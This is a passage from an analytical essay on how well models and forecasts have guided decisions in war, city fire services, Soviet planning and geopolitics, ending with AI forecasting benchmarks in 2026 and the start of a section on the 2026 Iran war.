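The U-boat crews in the Atlantic adapted repeatedly and still lost. They attacked in packs, moved to waters that Allied aircraft could not reach, and in 1942 began carrying receivers that detected the aircraft's radar. Early in 1943 the Allies introduced radar on a shorter wavelength, which the receivers could not pick up, and the Germans took months to field one that could. Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May 1943, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes. Germany designed much faster submarines, but hardly any were ready for combat before it surrendered.

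The Germans adapted slowly because they often had to build new equipment, whereas the North Vietnamese could reroute a convoy or cut another road. German losses were also hard to replace, since a lost U-boat usually took a trained crew of about 50 with it and no ally would supply another.

The U-boats also had to attack. A crew could survive by hiding, but then the merchant ships reached Britain, which was what the Allies wanted. The North Vietnamese, by contrast, could send fewer supplies one month and more the next, and their troops in the South could avoid battle when they ran short. Nalty considers this control over the pace of the fighting a main reason the bombing of the trail failed.

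The North Vietnamese army did worse when it gave up that control. During its siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the Americans moved sensors there from other projects. Even the Marines, who had opposed McNamara's barrier, agreed that the sensors tracked the enemy very well. Troops attacking a base have to come close to it, so the Americans knew where to listen. In the 1972 invasion, North Vietnam committed itself to long battles and could no longer stop to restock. American aircraft hit its troops, railways and ports at the same time, and the offensive failed to conquer the South. The Americans were also bombing more kinds of target by then, so the change in North Vietnam's tactics may not explain the whole difference.

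A weaker side does not always adapt well. In 2003, less than a year after Van Riper's surprise attack, the real Iraqi army fought far more conventionally than he had, and American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Saddam Hussein's officers had good reason to fear acting without orders. American troops then fought insurgents for years. The insurgents worked in small groups, changed their methods often and did not need to hold a city to keep the war going.

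Hamas needed to get past Israel's border barrier only once. Its attack on 7 October 2023 cancelled Israel's lead in surveillance for a day but not its lead in firepower. In the war that followed, Israel killed most of the commanders who had planned the attack, along with tens of thousands of other people in Gaza. Even without predicting the attack, Israel could have limited the damage by keeping more soldiers near the border. It had kept so few there partly because it trusted the barrier and the forecast.

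## Did modelling fare better in cities, planned economies and peacetime warning?

If forecasts failed only because enemies adapt, modelling should do better where there is no enemy. New York in the late 1960s provided a test. Fire alarms there rose from 116,000 a year in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies (an engine or ladder truck and its crew) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, almost one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in RAND, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute.

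Peter Kolesar, a member of its fire team, later co-wrote a history of the work, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Green and Kolesar recall that the researchers rode to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up punch cards of old alarms. Some firefighters suspected them of being efficiency experts and threw their stopwatches against the firehouse walls.

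### The square-root law

The team's most useful result came from a conversation. Kolesar wondered why there was no simple law for how many fire companies a city needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that the distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of companies. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose *N* companies are free to respond in a district of area *A*, and their stations are evenly spaced. Each one covers a patch of area *A*/*N*.
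2. If the patches are squares, each side is √(*A*/*N*) long.
3. On a street grid, an engine drives some distance east or west and some distance north or south. From a station in the middle of the square, each part averages a quarter of a side, so the average trip is half a side, or 0.5 × √(*A*/*N*).
4. Other layouts change the 0.5 but not the square root, because doubling every length on a map quadruples every area.

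Stations scattered at random would give about 0.63 instead of 0.5. *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975), a RAND guide for other cities, puts the real figure for fire engines at about 0.55 and defines *N* as the number of companies stationed in the district minus the average number busy. *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) confirmed the law with simulations and measurements.

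The team also found from stopwatch data that trips longer than 0.38 miles take about 0.65 minutes plus 1.70 minutes per mile. This table applies both formulas to two invented districts.

| | Crowded district | Suburban district |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 4 | 12 |
| Companies stationed there | 10 | 4 |
| Companies busy, on average | 3 | 0.25 |
| Average distance to a fire | 0.42 miles | 0.98 miles |
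| Time for a trip of that length | 81 seconds | 139 seconds |
| The same after closing one company | 85 seconds | 156 seconds |

The crowded district would still get much faster service after losing a company, so a planner who wants equal travel times should close one there. But if every call takes equally long to deal with, the crowded district has twelve times as many calls. For each suburban call, closing a company in the crowded district would add 3.4 seconds to each of twelve calls, or 41 seconds in all, while closing a suburban company would add 17 seconds to one call. A planner who wants to minimise the total delay should therefore close the suburban company. Planners can't use the square-root law to decide which aim is right, and Walker describes a later RAND model that let fire chiefs choose a balance between them.

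### What a minute was worth

The city judged its fire service by response time, although it wanted to reduce deaths and damage. In a 1975 article, which Thomson (2012) quotes in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, the modellers presumed that faster responses would reduce both, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

The modellers used response time because it was much easier to measure than the good a fire company did. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017), the modellers' most persistent critics, describe an internal memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing fire damage with the distance crews had travelled. Among the difficulties he listed were that nobody knew how long most fires had burned before someone noticed them, and that some fires grew much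 faster than others. The models also measured time only until a company reached the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and usually took longer in a crowded tenement.

In November 1972 New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*). More cuts followed as the city ran out of money. By 1978 it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and some neighbourhoods sued, and Green and Kolesar think the analysis helped the city win.

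They also say the project, which cost about $500,000 a year, saved $5 million a year on a budget of $375 million. The team won the 1975 Lanchester Prize for a method of relocating fire companies during busy periods, second prize in a 1974 competition for practical work, and a NATO prize in 1976. The awards are good evidence that other specialists admired the work, but they don't show whether New Yorkers were as safe as before.

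### Did the models burn down the Bronx?

During the 1970s, fire and abandonment destroyed large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods. The journalist Joe Flood's 2010 book, *The Fires*, blames cuts to the fire service. Penguin Random House's summary of the book says that withdrawing fire protection on the basis of RAND's models displaced more than 600,000 people. Flood tells it as a story of good intentions, and *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, criticises him for leaving out race. Wallace and Wallace argue that officials wanted poor black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods to shrink, and that RAND provided a scientific excuse.

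The Wallaces' technical criticisms are stronger than their claims about motives. RAND compared response times only among districts with similar fire hazards, but the Wallaces say its hazard classes grouped very different neighbourhoods together. They add that 11 of the 15 units in the stopwatch study were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine company. The travel formula seems to hold despite this narrow sample, since researchers later got similar results in other cities.

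Choosing response time as the measure did more harm. Cities put many fire companies where there are many fires, so response times there are short. When money runs out, a city that follows a rule protecting response times closes companies in those same places. Thomson found this pattern again in New York's closures of 2003 and its proposed closures of 2011, when 21 of 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

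That doesn't show the closures caused most of the destruction. Alarms had nearly doubled in the five years before RAND arrived, and landlords were already abandoning buildings. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's rebuttal, *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, defends her relative John O'Hagan, the fire chief who made the cuts. She counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. Citywide fire deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, before the cuts, and fell to 245 in 1975. Building fires fell from 56,810 in 1976 to 44,670 in 1978, although most of the closed companies had not reopened. But serious harm on particular blocks might not show up in citywide figures. The best test would compare blocks that lost a nearby company with similar blocks that did not. Thomson complains that the department did remarkably little research on the effects of its decisions.

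Accounts also differ on how much RAND influenced the closures. Wolfe says RAND's analysts were not in the room when the department decided. In 1975, when the cuts still looked like a success, Walker called the square-root law the principal model behind the 1972 decision.

Politics influenced which of RAND's ideas the city used. The analysts pointed out that the city kept the same number of crews on duty all day even though fires and false alarms peaked in the evening, but the firefighters' union defeated every plan to change the shifts. Wallace and Wallace say that the fire companies the city later reopened were mostly in racially mixed, gentrifying areas whose residents had the influence to demand them.

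### Modelling a whole city

Other modellers were more ambitious. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had helped to invent computer memory, simulated an imaginary city over 250 years. His computer kept running totals of businesses, homes and people. At each step it added new arrivals and buildings and subtracted departures and demolitions, at rates that depended on things like jobs, taxes and the supply of housing.

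Forrester concluded that cheap public housing could make a poor city poorer, because it attracted more people without jobs and took up land that employers might have used. He preferred demolishing some slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses. The argument was coherent, but he based the model's rates mostly on judgement and conversations with people who knew cities, and did little statistical testing. The model also had no suburbs and stopped counting poor people once they left the city, so a policy that merely pushed them into the next town would have looked like a success.

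The planner Douglass Lee attacked the whole field of large-scale urban modelling in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973). He thought the models tried to answer too many questions at once and needed more data than any city had. Their results were still usually too coarse for a real decision, such as what to build in a particular neighbourhood. Adding detail made a model harder to understand, and its equations could interact in ways its builders had not intended and could not trace. Lee also complained about the cost. He advised planners to start with a specific problem and use the simplest model that would help.

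The fire team came to a similar conclusion about simplicity. Green and Kolesar write that the team's simplest model, which estimated travel times from each firehouse to each alarm box, was the most influential and lasted longest. They say some of the more elegant mathematics was done partly to keep academics on the project by giving them something to publish. But the dispute over response times showed that even a simple model can be built around the wrong goal.

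### When people respond to the policy

Even a well-tested model of a city can fail once officials act on it, because people adjust to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976.

His main target was the apparent trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Suppose that unemployment in a country is

6% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

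When people are used to 2% inflation and it unexpectedly reaches 4%, employers see their prices rising faster than wages and hire more workers, so unemployment falls from, say, 6% to 5%. An analyst who looks at past data will find that unemployment is one point lower when inflation is two points higher. But if the government aims for 4% inflation every year, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly. Unemployment returns to 6%, while inflation stays at 4%. Goodhart's law is closely related, since it also concerns patterns that break down when a government relies on them.

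The workers in this example want to be able to afford their groceries, and are not trying to defeat the government. New York's new alarm boxes, which let a caller speak to a dispatcher, had a similar problem. The city planned to send the right number of engines to each fire, and only one if nobody spoke. According to Wallace and Wallace, many callers left before the dispatcher answered, and false alarms increased wherever the city installed the boxes. Planners could not have predicted this from old alarm records, because those came from people using a different kind of box.

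The Lucas critique doesn't apply equally to every part of a model. Closing a fire station leaves the street map unchanged, so the square-root law should still hold. But the closure might change the number of fires, for instance if landlords decide that a neighbourhood with worse protection is no longer worth repairing. Lucas thought economists should build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's underlying preferences. That is good advice, but those things are often hard to identify.

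### Soviet planning by computer

Soviet planners could tell factories what to do, so in theory they had less need to predict how people would respond. They also had excellent mathematicians. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, who had been helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines, published an early version of linear programming, a method for getting the most out of limited resources.

For example, a factory might need equal numbers of parts A and B. In an hour, one lathe can make 20 of either part, while another can make 10 As or 30 Bs. If each lathe makes equal numbers of both parts, together they produce 17.5 pairs an hour. If the first lathe instead makes only As, and the second spends a quarter of its time on As and the rest on Bs, they produce 22.5 pairs an hour, 29% more with no new equipment.

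Linear programming finds the best plan when there are too many machines and products to work it out this way. It also shows what each resource is worth. Another hour on the first lathe would add 15 pairs, and another hour on the second would add 7.5. These values resemble market prices, which made them politically awkward in the Soviet Union, where official theory derived value from labour. In 1942 Kantorovich finished a book on planning the whole economy, but he could not publish it until 1959. He shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics.

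His method worked well on small problems, such as cutting steel sheets with less waste. Planning the whole economy would have been far harder, because the Soviet Union made millions of distinct products. With a standard method, the work grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of products, so a million products take at least a billion times as much calculation as a thousand. Shortcuts reduce the work, because most products need only a few of the others as inputs, but Soviet computers of the 1960s would still have been far too weak. Modern computers would do much better, so this limit has weakened.

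A faster computer would not have stopped managers from giving planners false figures. Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who revealed his factory's full capacity would get a harder target. Suppose the manager of the first lathe says it can make only 15 parts an hour instead of 20. The best plan for those figures yields 18.75 pairs, a sixth fewer than the factory could have made. Officials in Uzbekistan, by contrast, exaggerated output, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s they collected payment for millions of tonnes of nonexistent cotton.

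The managers had the figures and could easily have sent them, but they had good reason to send false ones. This differs from the problem Hayek described, in which knowledge never reaches the centre because it is local and soon out of date.

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to collect better data. It would have had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones, and would have let planners see what was happening in factories almost immediately. He expected it to cost about 20 billion roubles over 15 years.

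A network like that would have made some lies easier to catch, because planners could have compared a factory's reported deliveries with its customers' records. It would also have shifted power among the ministries, which guarded their own information. When the Politburo considered the plan in 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. The government approved a much weaker version, and the ministries built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. Despite its enormous power over citizens, the dictatorship could not easily make its own officials share information. Money and poor equipment were also obstacles, but Glushkov never got to find out whether they were decisive.

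### A score for the danger of war

Soviet planners also supplied secret economic data to VRYAN, a very different computer model run by the KGB, the Soviet security and spy service. Its name came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer judge the balance of power with the United States without a computer. A US presidential advisory board described the model in a secret 1990 review, which the National Security Archive obtained in 2015.

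The model went into use in 1979. It had a database of 40,000 weighted items, which reportedly covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The computer set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
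| 45 | The calculated score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB would warn that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Most of its members had trained as engineers, and the reviewers suspected that a single number from a scientific-looking model appealed to them.

The score rested on the assumption that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead, and no amount of data could test this. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by a third, the score would have dropped from 60 to 45 without anyone in Washington becoming more willing to start a war. Even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

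Factories and manpower had mattered greatly in a war that lasted years, but they were a poor guide to whether the Soviet Union could deter a nuclear attack. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. The planners would have considered that a failure, even though it meant some 1,500 nuclear explosions.

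In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB began RYAN, a worldwide search for warning signs. Its *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs in politics, military activity, civil defence and the work of intelligence agencies. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues doubted the threat but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then take those reports as evidence that it had been right to worry.

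### How close did the model come to causing a war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and Soviet air forces went on higher alert. General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response, although he did not know how worried the Soviets might be. Reviewers in 1990 thought the United States might accidentally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

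Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The CIA (1997) concluded that their fear was more likely genuine than propaganda. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. But Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found that the Soviet side watched Able Archer fairly calmly and that the RYAN search was far from operational at the time. An East German Stasi (1984) note on talks with the KGB partly supports him, since the two services were still discussing a new early-warning system nine months after the exercise.

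The computer's role is even less certain than the fear. The score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain what happened in November 1983, and the reviewers found no evidence that the model was connected to any military plan. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including the German surprise attack of 1941 and new American missiles in Europe that they thought could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. An American intelligence estimate of 1988 suggested that the results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. That seems the most reasonable conclusion, and the model probably did so by making an existing fear look more scientific.

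American analysts also erred in 1984, when they confidently judged that Soviet leaders did not really fear an attack, despite having little evidence about what those leaders thought. The reviewers recommended that in such cases analysts set out several explanations and estimate how likely each was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A president might then avoid a provocative exercise even if he thought Soviet fear was unlikely.

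### Compared with Vietnam

Adaptive enemies clearly don't explain all of these failures. Response time, like the body count, was easier to measure than what officials wanted. Soviet managers gave false reports for much the same reason as some American units: their superiors judged them by the numbers. VRYAN's makers assumed they knew how a foreign government would react, as Rostow did when he predicted that bombing would make Hanoi give in.

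Modelling worked better in peacetime when the task was narrow. Fire engines took about as long to arrive as the formula predicted, and Kantorovich's methods saved materials, just as larger convoys had saved ships in wartime. Soviet managers could hide their output but had no reason to destroy it, whereas an army in Vietnam faced both false reports and an enemy who attacked the roads.

The clearest difference from Vietnam is in the analysts' authority. During the Vietnam War, officials ignored or buried many accurate forecasts, which suggests that analysts needed more influence. New York's analysts had that influence, and the city used their work to close fire companies without knowing how much harm a minute's delay would cause. The KGB's model reportedly reached the Politburo every month, which was more access than the CIA's Vietnam analysts had, but its central assumption was almost certainly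 wrong.

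## How far ahead can politics and war be forecast?

Nobody could check the KGB's war-danger score, because the attack it was supposed to warn of never came. To find out how far ahead people can forecast, researchers need many questions with clear answers, forecasts stated as probabilities, and a way to score them.

Most studies of forecast accuracy use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The table compares the score of a 70% forecast of a coup with those of two simpler forecasts.

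| Forecast | Score if there is a coup | Score if there is no coup |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 50%, from someone with no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20%, the base rate | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The base rate is how often such events happen. Suppose two of ten unstable countries have coups. Someone who gives every country a 20% chance has an average squared error of 0.16 (lower is better). An analyst who gives three countries 70% and the rest 10% scores 0.074 if both coups are among her three. If only one is, she scores 0.194, which is worse than using the base rate. Her choices were still better than chance, but she was too confident in them. With forecasts of 33% and 14%, she would have scored 0.152, slightly better than the base rate.

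*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores AI forecasts on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It warns that a low Brier score alone does not show how much a forecaster knows. If an event happens in one month out of a hundred, a person who always answers "no" will average 0.01.

### Experts, from one year to twenty-five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people, mostly about the next one to five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, since the study never showed that experts were no better than chance. But specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and also struggled to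 beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Everyone was less accurate about events further in the future. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

Evidence on the accuracy of forecasts beyond five years is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, because a proper test takes at least ten years. Tetlock ran a small test alongside his other work. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a few dozen people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

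| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 | 9 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The trend lines that Tetlock and colleagues fitted imply that, on nuclear weapons, specialists forecasting 25 years ahead would score about 0.06 and other forecasters about 0.08, where lower is better. A forecaster who somehow knew the true base rate and gave it for every country would score 0.105. On borders, forecasters would score about 0.16, compared with 0.174 for the base rate. So even at 25 years, these forecasters had not quite reached their forecasting horizon, the point where they do no better than the base rate, although they were close to it on borders.

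A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well people ranked the countries by how likely they were to go nuclear within 25 years. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear in that time and one that did not, the specialists had a 97% chance of having rated the first as more likely to do so, and the others had an 89% chance.

These results are encouraging but fragile. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give people a chance. Pakistan and North Korea were already working on nuclear weapons in 1997, so it was easy to rate them above Sweden. Nobody could have used the same knowledge to predict who would be the American president in 2022.

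### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research office ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world politics, most of which resolved within a year. A team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won it with thousands of volunteers. The team put the top 2% of its volunteers into groups and called them superforecasters. Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable at telling what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

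In this case, greater skill let people forecast five times as far ahead. Skill helped far more than precision did on the pinball table, where a thousandfold improvement added about four bounces to the forecast. But the ordinary forecasters were volunteers with plenty of room to improve, and another fivefold gain would require forecasting four years ahead.

### Predicting deaths in war

Peace researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run a forecasting project called the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS). In the first of its two competitions, teams predicted how the number of deaths in armed conflicts would change over the following months. Most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change, as Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*.

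For the later competition, 13 teams predicted deaths in conflicts involving a government, month by month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They could forecast for every country, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. The organisers wanted a spread of possible death tolls from each team instead of one number. An expected toll of 1.2 might mean a death or two every month, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths, and an aid agency would prepare differently for each. The main score is in effect the sum of the Brier scores for a team's forecasts of whether the toll will exceed zero, one, two and so on.

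The teams had to beat a benchmark called "conflictology". *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains that the benchmark takes a place's death tolls from 12 recent months and treats each as equally likely to recur. If a district had no deaths in nine of those months, the forecast is a 75% chance of none. In February 2025, more than halfway through, the benchmark led both the country and the local rankings, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute that helps run the project. These standings were interim, but they put the benchmark ahead of teams that had neural networks and about a hundred variables to work with.

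Conflict models do better in other comparisons. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that both the ViEWS model and a newer one, HydraNet, clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures, though not on the Brier score. A no-change forecast is probably easier to beat than conflictology, since it gives no range of outcomes. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that in the earlier contest an average of many models did significantly better than the typical entry.

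Simple baselines do well because both heavy fighting and peace tend to continue from one month to the next. Hegre and colleagues found no deaths in 87% of country-months. A baseline that copies the past will miss every new war, but new wars are so rare that this barely reduces its overall accuracy.

Because wars rarely begin, useful warnings are hard to produce. If three of 150 peaceful countries will go to war this year, a model that correctly flags two of them and raises false alarms for only 10% of the others will issue about 17 warnings. About 15 of those will be wrong, so a government that acted on every warning would soon start ignoring them.

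Leaders also hide their plans. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 1999 that if both sides could foresee how a war would go, they could usually strike a bargain instead of fighting, so the wars that do happen tend to start from something an observer could not see either. For wars already under way, *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests its model six months ahead because it judges that twelve is probably beyond reliable prediction, though it does not measure that limit.

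### Kabul and Kyiv

In the spring of 2021, American intelligence agencies thought the Afghan government might last up to two years after foreign troops left. By late June they had cut this estimate to as little as six months. Around 10 August, officials told reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city on 15 August.

Each estimate was more accurate than the last, which is some credit to the analysts. But they kept revising in the same direction, and a forecaster who can guess the direction of her next revision should adjust her current estimate accordingly.

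Six months later the agencies made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine's defenders. They had correctly warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade. But early in February 2022 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of an invasion. The Ukrainians held the city, and the Russians withdrew from the area after about five weeks.

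Missing data explains part of both errors. The Afghan forces had 300,000 men on paper, but commanders had invented many of them and kept their pay. The agencies also overrated the Russian army, whose units were short of men and ran out of fuel.

They would not have been enough, because both forecasts also depended on whether people would fight. General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had also dissented about Hanoi in 1964, reportedly judged it more accurately, partly because it had commissioned opinion polls in Ukraine. So some evidence on will to fight was available, and most analysts gave it too little weight.

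Polls of soldiers can still mislead, because what each soldier does depends on what he expects the others to do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in how one member of a group responds to the others can change what the whole group does. If one of 100 garrisons will surrender on its own, another once one has surrendered, another once two have, and so on up to the last, all 100 will give up. But if the garrison that was waiting for one surrender decides to wait for two, only the first will surrender, and the difference between the two armies would be hard to detect in a survey.

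Leaders' decisions can also affect the outcome. President Ashraf Ghani fled Kabul on the day it fell, while President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv and filmed himself there. An analyst writing weeks earlier would have had to predict what one man would do under threat. In both cases, a reasonable forecast would have covered a wide range of outcomes, including a collapse within days and a long defence. Leaving out either possibility was an avoidable error, even if nobody could have known which would happen.

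### AI forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, compares them on a rolling set of questions called ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier round in which the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the humans on questions taken from prediction markets.

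Tournaments on the website Metaculus have had similar results. An AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time in September, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The humans led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is well within what chance could produce, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

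Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main complaint is fair. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

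Both humans and machines could also see the market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested 527 sets of forecasts against that price. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the price and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This does not refute the claim of parity between humans and machines, but the market price may already reflect much of what both know.

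All these results concern the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and in April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were the shortest-range ones. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score them over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment, which is to have an AI with no knowledge of modern events try to predict them.

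It also notes that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions matter more to governments, which need a forecast for each policy option but only ever see the result of the one they choose. Rostow's question in 1964 was conditional: if the United States bombs North Vietnam, will Hanoi stop? The institute's researchers are now testing AIs on a strategy game, Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

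### The forecasters who expected too little

AI itself has been one of the hardest subjects to forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

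Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. This works well when the future resembles the past, as it does in most wars from one month to the next, and badly when a trend is speeding up. But Todd's examples are not independent. Someone who underestimated AI's general progress would also have underestimated its progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, so the list may count one large error many times. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or GDP by then.

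### Which decisions need a long forecast

A forecaster who is reliable only a few months ahead can still gain a lot where decisions are small, frequent and quickly settled. Betting is the clearest example. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He is one lucky winner among many bettors, but he didn't need to forecast the next decade. Decisions about convoy sizes, patrol routes and ammunition deliveries don't require that either. The mistake about Kyiv partly involved decisions of this kind, since the United States could send more weapons once it saw the Ukrainians fighting, and by April 2022 it was sending howitzers.

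Some decisions, such as invading a country, promising to defend an ally or designing a submarine that will serve for 30 years, produce results late and are hard or impossible to reverse. Better forecasts of the next four months help little with these decisions. They need longer-range forecasts, and there is no good evidence yet that people or machines can supply those, except on slow-moving matters like the ones in Tetlock's 25-year study.

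A government can sometimes manage without a precise forecast by preparing for several outcomes. If being caught in a collapsing Kabul was twenty times as bad as evacuating people early, a 5% chance of a sudden collapse was enough to justify starting. But President Joe Biden said that Afghan leaders had discouraged a mass evacuation because it might cause a crisis of confidence. If garrisons were watching one another for signs of defeat, acting on the forecast of a collapse could have helped cause one.

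Leaders can also try to get around the problem by splitting one big decision into many small ones. Lyndon Johnson did this in Vietnam, where he escalated in steps and could in principle have stopped after any of them. Each step soon produced evidence that the policy was not working, but it also committed the country more deeply and made it harder for him to turn back, as Robert Johnson's team had warned.

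## The 2026 Iran war: AI-assisted targeting and the strategic result

In February 2026, President Donald Trump was deciding whether to order a full-scale attack on Iran. He asked Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, whether it was the right move, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Gabbard warned him that killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, could produce a harder-line government that was more willing to pursue nuclear weapons. She also thought Iran would probably attack American forces and allies across the Middle East, and she expected it to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a large share of the world's oil exports.

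The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, finished an assessment the same month. It concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. AP's *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn't likely to change leadership* reported that the council expected the establishment to arrange a succession and saw no opposition group strong or united enough to take over.

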